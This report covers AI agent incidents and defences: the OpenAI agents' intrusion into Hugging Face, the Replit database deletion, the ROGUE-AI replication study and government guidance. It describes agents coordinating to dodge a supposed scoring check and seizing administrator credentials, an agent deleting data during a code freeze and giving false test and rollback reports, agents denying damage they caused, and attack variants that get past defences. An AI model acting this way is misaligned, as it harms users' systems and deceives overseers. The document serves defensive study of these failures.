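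Real attempts are not independent, and here that helped the attackers because the agents shared results on an improvised message board inside the package service. Without sharing, agents working in parallel could waste much of their effort repeating the same failures. OpenAI said this let the agents move quite rapidly, in a talk quoted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026). The agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

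Defenders also have more to investigate. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's main lesson, that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A shared password that a human attacker might have overlooked for years becomes an urgent problem when hundreds of agents can search for it over a weekend.

### Estimating the damage before a stop

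A rough estimate of the damage multiplies four numbers:

harmful actions = actions per agent per hour × number of agents × share of actions that do harm × hours until someone detects and stops them

Suppose a company has 50 agents updating customer accounts, and each makes 10 changes an hour. A faulty instruction makes 2% of the changes harmful, and the company takes 12 hours to notice and stop the agents. By then, the agents have made an estimated 50 × 10 × 0.02 × 12 = 120 harmful changes. The next table shows how each number affects the result. All figures are invented.

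| Change | Actions per agent per hour | Agents | Harmful share | Hours to stop | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 2% | 12 | 120 |
| A rate limit halves the agents' pace. | 5 | 50 | 2% | 12 | 60 |
| Narrower permissions block most of the harmful changes. | 10 | 50 | 0.5% | 12 | 30 |
| The company uses fewer agents. | 10 | 10 | 2% | 12 | 24 |
| An alert leads to a stop within an hour. | 10 | 50 | 2% | 1 | 10 |
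| All four | 5 | 10 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.25 |

The last result means about one harmful action in every four such incidents. No single measure has to be perfect, because their effects multiply.

After the intrusion, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The results were preliminary, and OpenAI created the test after it knew what had gone wrong. Even a few agents that remained harmful could do serious damage if others copied them.

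The formula assumes a fixed number of agents, so copying is a problem for it too. Suppose a fault starts in one agent and the number affected doubles every two hours, so 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 agents are active in successive two-hour periods. At the same pace and harmful share as before, they take about 25 harmful actions in 12 hours but only about three in the first six. Halving the response time would therefore prevent almost nine-tenths of the harmful actions, compared with half if the number of agents were fixed.

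The formula fails when one action can cause most of the loss. PocketOS lost its production database to a single request that took effect within nine seconds, too quickly for a rate limit or an on-call team to prevent the loss. At Hugging Face, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access across several clusters at 22:43 UTC on 11 July. The formula counts that step as one action, the same as a failed login. A company has to ask whether an irreversible action, or one that uses a powerful credential, should be possible at all.

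The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were fairly careful with destructive requests. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that every such request they made to the company's cloud provider was only a simulation. Real requests could have caused a much larger loss with the same number of actions.

### When one agent's error becomes another's input

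A cascade begins when one agent makes a mistake and others rely on the result. For example, an agent might misread an invoice for £1,500 as £15,000 and record the wrong amount. A second agent schedules the payment from that record, and a third uses the schedule to decide that the company needs a loan. Only the first agent looked at the invoice, so the others could do their jobs correctly and still make the error worse.

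Within four hours of setting up the message board, the agents in the ExploitGym test had worked out how to generate the required answers. But a paper about the test had led them to think that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

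The agent that started the board passed the false belief to a successor, which organised much of the later work. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the generated answers, and hundreds joined projects to get round a check that did not exist. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. Some agents probably took the belief directly from the paper, but agents used the board to turn it into a shared plan. If anyone had tested the belief by submitting an answer and learning the result, the agents might have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

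During its active periods, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. An error by such a coordinator can reach many agents that never communicate with it directly.

More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. Agents also used the board to share useful discoveries. When one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others were using the method within hours, according to Greenblatt.

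These figures describe a real incident, not an experiment, so they do not show how much of the growth came from agents influencing each other. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which would have increased the numbers anyway. It launched tens of thousands of agents in all, most of which never joined the board. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to sort the messages.

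The handover tests by Menon and colleagues and the three-agent attack by Peters-Gill and colleagues support the basic mechanism, though on a much smaller scale.

Requiring later agents to check the original evidence before they take serious actions can interrupt a cascade. In the invoice example, the payment agent would check the amount against the invoice, not just the first agent's record. Asking another agent to confirm the record would not help if that agent read the same wrong figure. The check takes time and duplicates work, so it makes most sense for payments, deletions and changes of access. OpenAI also plans to train agents to better resist messages from unverified channels, but a separate check would still be useful when the sender is genuine but mistaken.

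### Rate limits and automatic suspension

A rate limit caps how many actions an account can take in a given period. It works well against a runaway agent that deletes thousands of records, but a general limit might have done little to protect Hugging Face. The agents averaged 163 actions an hour, which is modest for a computer system, and did some of their most useful searching on the quietest days. A limit on each agent would have been weaker still, because hundreds of agents shared the work.

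Limits are more useful when they cover rare and powerful actions and count everything done with the same credential. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the agents used one stolen key to register devices on Hugging Face's private network 181 times. Noze, summarising the same technical account, gives 181 as the number of registered devices the agents reached. If the first reading is right, a limit of ten new devices a day would have blocked most of the registrations and given staff a clear warning. It would also get in the way of a company replacing 300 laptops, so somebody has to be able to raise the limit for a planned job.

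Automatic suspension stops an agent as soon as a monitor finds something suspicious, without waiting for a person. The working time lost depends on how many agents it stops. Suppose a company has 200 agents that each take 50 actions an hour, and the monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000, which produces one false alarm an hour. If staff need half an hour to clear each alarm, suspending only the flagged agent loses about 0.25% of the agents' working time, while suspending all 200 loses about a third.

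Narrow suspension is therefore much less disruptive, but it can miss agents that work together. When the attackers at Hugging Face lost one of their temporary machines, they set up their tools again on another. On 20 July, besides stopping individual agents, OpenAI had to disable 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts they had created. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

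A reasonable compromise is to suspend a single agent on a weak signal, and to suspend every agent with the same credential or task when there is evidence that they share access. This requires a list of which agents are running and what they use, like the inventory of connections that would have helped Salesloft's customers. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by workload, agent type or task.

Pausing an agent is usually safer than terminating it, because a false alarm then causes only a delay. Pausing still needs care when an agent is halfway through a job. If an agent is paused after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, somebody has to fix the problem by hand.

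Some actions can also wait for a check without stopping the agent. Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The agents had no such reviewer during the test, so they had no chance to adapt to it.

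### Alerts that reach someone with the power to stop

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that serious alerts now page a responder within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI's most severe alerts also page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

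This is a useful change because uncertainty now leads to a pause by default. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the whole process should take about an hour. On 19 July, the process could have led to a pause by about 13:00 UTC, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

The new rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because it covers uncertain alerts, not real ones that somebody wrongly considers harmless. Staff had correctly traced the network scanning to a test but thought it did not justify stopping the run. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around a network boundary, and who may decide to pause them.

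OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its reviews after studying this incident, so they may be less effective against a different one.

Frequent false alarms would undermine any of these arrangements. An engineer woken three times a night for nothing will eventually dismiss alerts, and researchers whose tests keep stopping will ask for exemptions. As with alarms for drift, a company can reserve urgent responses for the most serious actions, but Hugging Face's missed weekend alert shows the risk of setting the threshold for an urgent response too high.

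### AI-assisted investigation

After the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. These agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Speed mattered because staff could not replace every stolen credential until they knew which ones the attacking agents had taken.

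Much of the evidence was also hard to read. According to noze, the agents had compressed and encoded the data they took, so an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, although a small company may not have the hardware to run one.

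Wijk and colleagues estimate that their AI analysis used about $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided, and they still had to allow for mistakes by the agents doing the analysis. An investigator can accept some errors in a first timeline, but someone should check the original log entries before deciding that a credential is safe to keep. If an analysis agent overlooks a stolen credential, an attacker can use it to get into more systems.

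## A controlled test of reported incidents: the ROGUE-AI study

Hugging Face and OpenAI could reconstruct their incident from logs, but the public learns of most agent failures from a news story or a few posts by the person affected. These reports usually give a cause that readers cannot check. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University published a method for checking the suspected cause by comparing a rebuilt incident with a copy that lacks only that cause. The test of approval by hash described earlier comes from the same project, ROGUE-AI.

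### The Replit deletion, July 2025

The study's main example is a deletion at SaaStr, a community for founders of online software businesses. In July 2025 its founder, Jason Lemkin, spent nine days building an application with Replit's coding agent, without a developer. Replit lets people create software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice called vibe coding. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin's posts were enthusiastic until about 17 July, when he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with invented data and false test reports.

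The agent then deleted the application's production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 18 July. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against unauthorised changes. However, The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) places Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings after a complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear which order he had repeated eleven times.

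The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, because Replit had no setting to enforce it. Lemkin complained about this publicly on 20 July, and the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. The platform also used a single database for both the preview and live versions of an application, which Lemkin had not realised.

Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. As in the PocketOS incident, the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. SaaStr calls this deception, though it also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain the mistake without any intent to deceive.

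Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones. Replit says in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify a production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Structural changes to the development database still reach production when the owner publishes the application, but only after the owner approves them.

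### A report as a claim to test

Lemkin also found no guarantee that Replit would run a unit test, a small automatic check of code, without deleting a database. Wang and colleagues built their version of the incident around a similar fault. They break each incident report into five parts.

| Part of the claim | In the Replit replication |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a faulty search for executives in a demonstration application |
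| Environment | A code repository under a code freeze |
| Hazard | Tests that use the production database |
| Action | Running the tests to check the fix |
| Harm | Loss of the production records |

The hazard is the part of the environment that supposedly led to the harm. Here, the test program recreates the table of executives each time it runs, and it shares a database with the live site, which is noted in the project's README. The matched control keeps the same task, freeze and tools, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

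For a model *M*, a hazard *H* and a harm *h*, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

τ_*M* = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

The "do" means that the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, so nothing else should differ between the two conditions. They estimate each probability by running the model several times and dividing the number of harmful sessions by the number that finished. If τ is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely for that model.

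In the Replit replication, the models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, so τ is about 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The results differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Luna never wiped the records in 60 repeated sessions or in 30 control sessions, so its estimated τ is 0, though its true harm rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. A shared database was therefore enough to cause the loss with some current models, but not all.

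An outsider could exploit the same fault. If running the tests erases the live data, anyone who can get the agent to run them, perhaps by reporting a bug, can delete it without direct access to the database or its password. Nobody is known to have tried this at SaaStr.

AI agents did most of the work of finding reports and building replications, which kept the average cost of a replication to $3.28. Several checks limited their mistakes. A script that behaved recklessly had to cause the harm when the hazard was present and never in the control. A model from a different company reviewed each build, and the builders could not add a rule, hint or pressure that the original report lacked. Ordinary software then checked the files, database rows or sent messages for harm. The tested agents' own accounts would have been unreliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in its final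 message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### Accidents in the wild and attacks in the laboratory

The search produced 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Checks against more detailed sources corrected 76 records and contradicted two. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Of the 253 incidents, 199 qualified for replication. In each, an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and researchers could rebuild the case without training a model.

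Of these, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72, and only two were prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers on commercial products were prompt injection. The remaining 38 incidents came from AI companies' own evaluations or from threat reports about attack campaigns.

Data loss was the most common harm in the real-world incidents, with 32 cases. The most common cause was a wrong target (23 cases), as when an agent deletes the right kind of thing in the wrong place. Another 21 cases came from unchecked authority, where an agent did roughly what someone asked but took a serious step that would have required a limit or a confirmation in a human process. An explicit rule from the user, such as a code freeze, was the issue in only seven cases.

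The way incidents become public partly explains the contrast, so the contrast doesn't show that prompt injection hardly matters outside the laboratory. Security researchers look for attacks because a new attack is publishable, and companies often fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. A person whose database disappears notices at once and may post about it the same day, while the victim of a silent theft like EchoLeak might never find out.

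Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found the same divide in a larger collection of 487 records. Only five of its 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 179 of its 202 records of accidents and attacks in the wild. They warn that these proportions reflect how events become known, not the risk of using an agent.

The proportion of attacks also depends heavily on what a catalogue includes. Of the 179 harmful events in their records, 92 were attacks and 87 were failures without an attacker. Wang and colleagues' figure of 62 in 72 is much higher, partly because they count only harm from an action the agent chose. That rule would exclude the Salesloft breach, in which the thief used Drift's tokens without going through its model. Kumar and colleagues also include cases in which the AI system was the target or a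 person acted on its output.

Evidence that accidents are common also comes from outside this comparison. Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied unintended harm by coding agents during ordinary work in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. In one case, an agent added a software package without checking that it would run on the live system, which crashed and needed an emergency rollback. According to Wang and colleagues, the study identified 547 such failures in 16,586 problem reports on GitHub. Because the study looked only for accidents, it cannot show whether attacks are rarer.

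### How often the harm happened again

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents, all with invented data and no connection to real services. They ran five models, usually three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6 Luna, at the low end, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and one of 549 without it.

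The study's headline figure is that 89% of the replications reproduced the reported harm. That includes results from older models and revised builds.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Current models caused harm, and the difference from the control was statistically significant. | 32 |
| Current models caused harm, but too rarely for a significant difference. | 23 |
| Current models caused harm, but no control session finished. | 2 |
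| Only older or weaker models caused harm. | 23 |
| A model caused harm after the researchers revised the replication. | 16 |
| No model caused harm. | 12 |

The five current models reproduced 57 of the 108 incidents, or 53%. The 23 that needed an older or weaker model include a trading agent's mistaken transfer of about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. Current models may no longer make such mistakes.

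When revising a replication, the researchers could only remove something that wasn't in the report, restore a detail that was, or give the agent more time, and they made the same change to the control. These rules guard against a rigged result. But the researchers stopped revising a replication once it produced the harm, and one harmful session was enough for it to count. The 89% is best read as the share of reports describing something that at least one model can be brought to do, not as a measure of how likely that behavior is.

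EchoLeak was among the 12 failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the planted request as an attack and refused it. Most of the other failures were deletions whose public reports described the harmful command but little of the work that led to it.

### Bad components, unchecked authority and injected text

An untrusted component is a tool or package that was malicious from the start or changed after approval, like the email package that copied every message. The next table compares harm rates for untrusted components, unchecked authority and instructions planted in data. It also includes the rate for all replications without an attacker.

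| Model | Untrusted component | Unchecked authority | Injected instruction | No attacker, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 32% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 43% | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 29% | 0% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | 44% | 22% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 43% | 28% | 29% |

Every model did worst with untrusted components, partly because a user had asked for the component, so following its setup steps looked like part of the job. In two of these replications, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm, however careful the model was. The rates for components are therefore a weaker measure of the models' judgement than the rates in the other columns.

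Wang and colleagues emphasise that accidents caused more harm than injected instructions for all five models, though the gap for DeepSeek was only one percentage point. But attacks also include malicious components, and when the researchers pooled all attacks, three of the five models had a higher harm rate with an attacker than without one.

The low rates for injected text also call for some caution. Twelve replications of published attacks on real products led to harm in only two of 180 sessions. But the planted text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the other 58 did not test the model's resistance. After the researchers restored missing product details to eight of these attacks, five succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, and between none and four succeeded against each of the current models. Unlike accidents, attacks can also be adapted to new models,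 because attackers can write new text for them.

Differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between replications explained 75%. In 18 replications all five models caused harm, and in 51 none did. Removing the hazard would have affected the outcome more than choosing a different one of these models. Newer models may still help somewhat. In a subset of 63 replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

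### Why a warning worked better than a rule

To find out why the agents caused harm when they encountered a hazard, the researchers took the replications that each model got wrong most often, mostly accidents, and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| An irrelevant note of the same length as the warning | 83% to 98% |
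| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| The safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

The notes appeared after each tool result. In the Replit case, the full warning was that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions with full warnings, but in 58% of sessions with notes that included the hazard but not its consequence. The irrelevant note made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come from interrupting the agent or giving it more to read.

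A rule such as "make no changes during the freeze" helps only if the agent recognises that its next action would break the rule. An agent that runs tests to check a repair may not recognise this as a change. Repeating the rule does not tell the agent that the tests would change something, and an agent told only that fact must still work out that the rule forbids running them. The full warning includes both the fact and the conclusion.

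The session records fit this explanation. A second model read 164 harmful sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini and found that the agent had already seen evidence of the hazard in 64 of them. The agent never identified it as a hazard before acting, even in the 15 sessions where it quoted the evidence.

In a more detailed test, the researchers stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the damaging step, changed one part of the text and had the same model choose again five times. In 118 sessions, at least one change removed most of the harm. The most common causes were that the agent's task included the step (63 sessions) and that the agent had not seen the hazard (53). Some sessions had both causes. In another 42 sessions, the model repeated the step even when directly shown a warning. DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for 37 of those, so a company using either model could not rely on warnings.

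Wang and colleagues recommend giving the warning at the moment of action, but their results on timing are less clear. Only an early warning worked in 19 sessions, and only a late one in six. In the 53 sessions where the agent had not seen the hazard, either warning was enough. Repeating the warning after every tool result, as in the main test, provides both an early and a late warning.

The larger difficulty is that someone must know about a hazard to write a warning about it. The researchers knew because the damage had already happened. A team that discovers its tests erase live data should move the tests to another database rather than add a warning. Warnings are more useful where software can work out the consequence, for example by counting the production records a command would delete before running it.

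Wang and colleagues also rebuilt part of the Hugging Face incident to compare a rule with a change in the environment. They ran 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them an impossible task, because a key they needed had supposedly gone to another agent. When a configuration line listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In other runs, a rule forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. These runs show that the rule did not prevent posting, but they cannot show how much it reduced posting, because they also mentioned scoring, which the original incident reports did not.

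### Defences and their adaptive variants

For 62 of the replications, the researchers added defences taken from the incident report or the supplier's later fix. They also wrote adaptive variants for 25 of these, in which the same harmful action took a different form to get past the defence. The table shows total results across all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, adaptive variant |
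|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as approved lists, narrow credentials and spending limits | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Tool checks did well until an action took a form they did not cover. One check searched outgoing messages for account balances but did not look inside attachments. Another blocked a list of forbidden web addresses, but GPT-5.6 Luna fetched the same data from an address that was not on the list. Both checks depended on recognising what a forbidden action looks like. A credential that cannot reach production data does not have this weakness, but the study groups such credentials with checks that do, so the 28% probably understates how effective narrow credentials can be.

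Data-flow tracking, which does not depend on how an action looks, remained almost as effective. Only Gemini and DeepSeek caused harm under its adaptive variants.

Confirmation got a perfect score largely because the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for. Real people are less reliable, and Motwani's memory experiment showed how quickly mistaken approvals allow harm again.

Requiring the user to confirm actions also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna completed, from 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence to 7 of 27 (26%). With data-flow tracking, it completed 18 of 27. Wang and colleagues think the agent either waited at the confirmation or needed a step that the user refused. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, which suggests that the confirmed tasks were easier on average. Luna's lower completion rate may come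 from how it handles a pause. A company could check whether its own agent has this problem by testing it on the same tasks with and without confirmation.

### How far the results apply

The replications ran in simplified settings with one basic agent program, whereas commercial products have their own prompts, tools and safeguards. The researchers therefore also tested two products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, on ten replications of destructive actions. Codex CLI used GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran each replication three times per product, with approval prompts turned off. Each product caused harm in 3 of its 30 sessions, all in one replication.

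That case came from Cowork, another Anthropic agent. Apple's iCloud service can move a file online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. A check of the copies found nothing wrong because they matched the placeholders. In the Replit case, both products stopped and asked for permission.

These low rates do not show that the products' safeguards prevented harm, because the same two models caused harm about as often in the researchers' own program, in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions. The models usually handled these cases well. Outside the Cowork case, each product also had only 27 sessions, all harmless, so the true harm rate could be as high as about 12%.

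Three runs per condition is a small sample for any single replication, so the researchers repeated 15 replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6 Luna. Harm occurred in exactly the same replications as before, but the rates were less stable. In one case, an agent edited a wiki without approval in one of three sessions at first and in 12 of 30 later. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the rate for a particular incident.

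Models also assigned the labels behind the catalogue's figures. Two models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements on 134 of the 253 incidents. An author checked 30 incidents at random and agreed with the attacker and cause labels for all of them. When a model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 and on the cause in 55. Even if the original label was wrong in all six disagreements about attackers, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had no attacker. The split between causes such as wrong target and unchecked authority is less certain.

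A replication's result can also depend on which model builds it. A different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The two sets had similar harm rates overall, but only 6 of the 11 pairs matched on whether the incident recurred. In 7 other replications, the control differed from the incident in more than the hazard, so part of the measured effect may have another cause.

Public reports seldom give the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the last tool result before the damage, so anyone building a replication has to guess them. In 51 replications, current models did not at first reproduce the incident. Eleven of these lacked a product detail that the report had omitted, such as whether the program displays images in an answer. Eight of the 11 worked once the researchers supplied the missing detail.

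## The 2026 government guidance and the defences for each failure

The ROGUE-AI study tested a few defences on rebuilt incidents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance that contains the procurement scenario, makes more than 100 recommendations but reports no tests of them. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five partner agencies. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026) and CISA on 1 May (CISA, 2026), so sources differ on its date.

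### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up. In one scenario, a company adds an outside scheduling component to its support agent without reviewing the component's access.
- Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in an unintended way. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart.
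- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent may invent a result that the next accepts as true.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents share a task and nobody can tell which of them caused a wrong payment.

These groups do not match the division into misconfiguration, drift and compromise. Prompt injection and an agent's own shortcuts are both behaviour risks, although only prompt injection involves an attacker. Excessive access and stolen credentials are both privilege risks. The groups help staff check a design before deployment, but after an incident staff still have to work out whether to correct a setting, restore an earlier version or look for an intruder.

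### Low-risk tasks and reversible actions

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest starting with little autonomy and expanding it in stages. They also point out that simplifying or dropping a low-value process may be safer than giving it to an agent.

The guidance does not define a low-risk task, and a task can sound less risky than it is. At Cline, the agent that sorted bug reports could run commands and shared a cache with the release process. A better assessment would be based on what the agent can reach and how much damage it could do there.

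Many of the recommendations cover high-impact actions, which an organisation that strictly followed this advice would not give to agents. These recommendations are still useful because some organisations will let agents do more than the agencies advise, and because a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action. The agencies want controls that prevent an agent from going from one to the other by itself.

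The agencies recommend planning for unexpected behaviour and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security methods and standards mature. Suppose an agent holds old files for 30 days before deleting them, which costs £200 a month in storage. If a mistaken deletion would cost £50,000, the delay is worth paying for when the chance of one is above 0.4% a month. Reversibility helps less against leaks, which are hard to undo.

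### Matching defences to failures

The table matches some of the main recommendations to the three failures. "Experiment" means researchers tested the measure or a close version of it. "Related experiment" means a test supports the reasoning behind the measure but not the measure itself, and "general practice" means the recommendation rests on experience with other software. In one of the experiments, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues attacked four open-source agents (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026).

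| Failure | Purpose | Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Prevent | Give each agent the minimum access its task needs. | Experiment: narrow credentials were among the tool checks that held harm to 4% of sessions in the ROGUE-AI study. |
| Misconfiguration | Detect | Log changes to privileges and audit them regularly. | General practice |
| Misconfiguration | Limit damage | Isolate agents from other systems. | Experiment: sandboxes blocked most attacks on the host computer in the tests by Pirch and colleagues. |
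| Misconfiguration | Restore | Make it possible to reverse an agent's actions. | Experiment: backups out of reach restored every protected record in Kaya and colleagues' scripted test. |
| Drift | Prevent | Set constraints that the agent cannot override. | Related experiment: restoring a rule after each compaction cut violations from 30% to zero in Chen's tests. |
| Drift | Detect | Compare the agent's objectives with an approved baseline. | General practice |
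| Drift | Limit damage | Reduce permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour. | General practice |
| Drift | Restore | Return to an earlier version that behaved well. | General practice |
| Compromise | Prevent | Allow only approved tools, in versions that staff verify regularly. | Experiment: checking a hash of the tool's description cut harmful sessions from 15 of 16 to none. |
| Compromise | Detect | Compare agents' reports with system logs. | Related experiment: Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage after 77 of 136 harmful sessions. |
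| Compromise | Limit damage | Issue credentials for privileged actions only when needed. | General practice |
| Compromise | Restore | Record what the agent retrieved and which tools it used. | Related experiment: records of origin let Motwani remove every planted memory. |

Some measures, such as narrow access, help with all three failures.

General security practice is enough to support some measures. For example, a credential that expires quickly is less useful to a thief whether or not an agent normally uses it. Experience with other software is less helpful for judging defences against drift, because ordinary programs do not lose an instruction halfway through a job. Comparing an agent's objectives with a baseline could also miss some drift. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini broke one rule increasingly often while its assigned task stayed the same. Das and colleagues' results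 give more support to another of the agencies' recommendations, which is to monitor the agent's reasoning.

The agencies also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules. These can work when a request plainly breaks the rule, as in Chen's tests. They were much less effective in the ROGUE-AI study, where agents often failed to recognise that an action was forbidden.

### Which actions need a person's approval

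The agencies want a person to approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it, since the logs may be the only evidence of an attack. To decide which other actions need approval, an organisation should consider how much harm an action could do, how likely the harm is and whether anyone could undo it.

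System designers or operators should decide in advance which actions need approval. The agencies explicitly say that the agent should not make this decision. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy would also conclude that deleting it needs no approval.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement between agents provides little protection if they all rely on the same false record, as in the earlier example of the misread invoice.

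Some of the examples are also too broad to apply literally. An agent that does research online sends data out of the network at almost every step, and nobody could review each request properly. With a list of approved destinations, routine requests could go through automatically, and a person would review only requests to new destinations.

### How frequent prompts weaken attention

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

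Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, but a high approval rate does not prove this. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests.

An experiment described in the August post provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

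Anthropic was testing its own product against human review, and the testers had none of their own data at risk. An engineer responsible for a production database would probably be more careful. But the stakes were low throughout, so they do not explain why refusals became rarer as the prompts accumulated.

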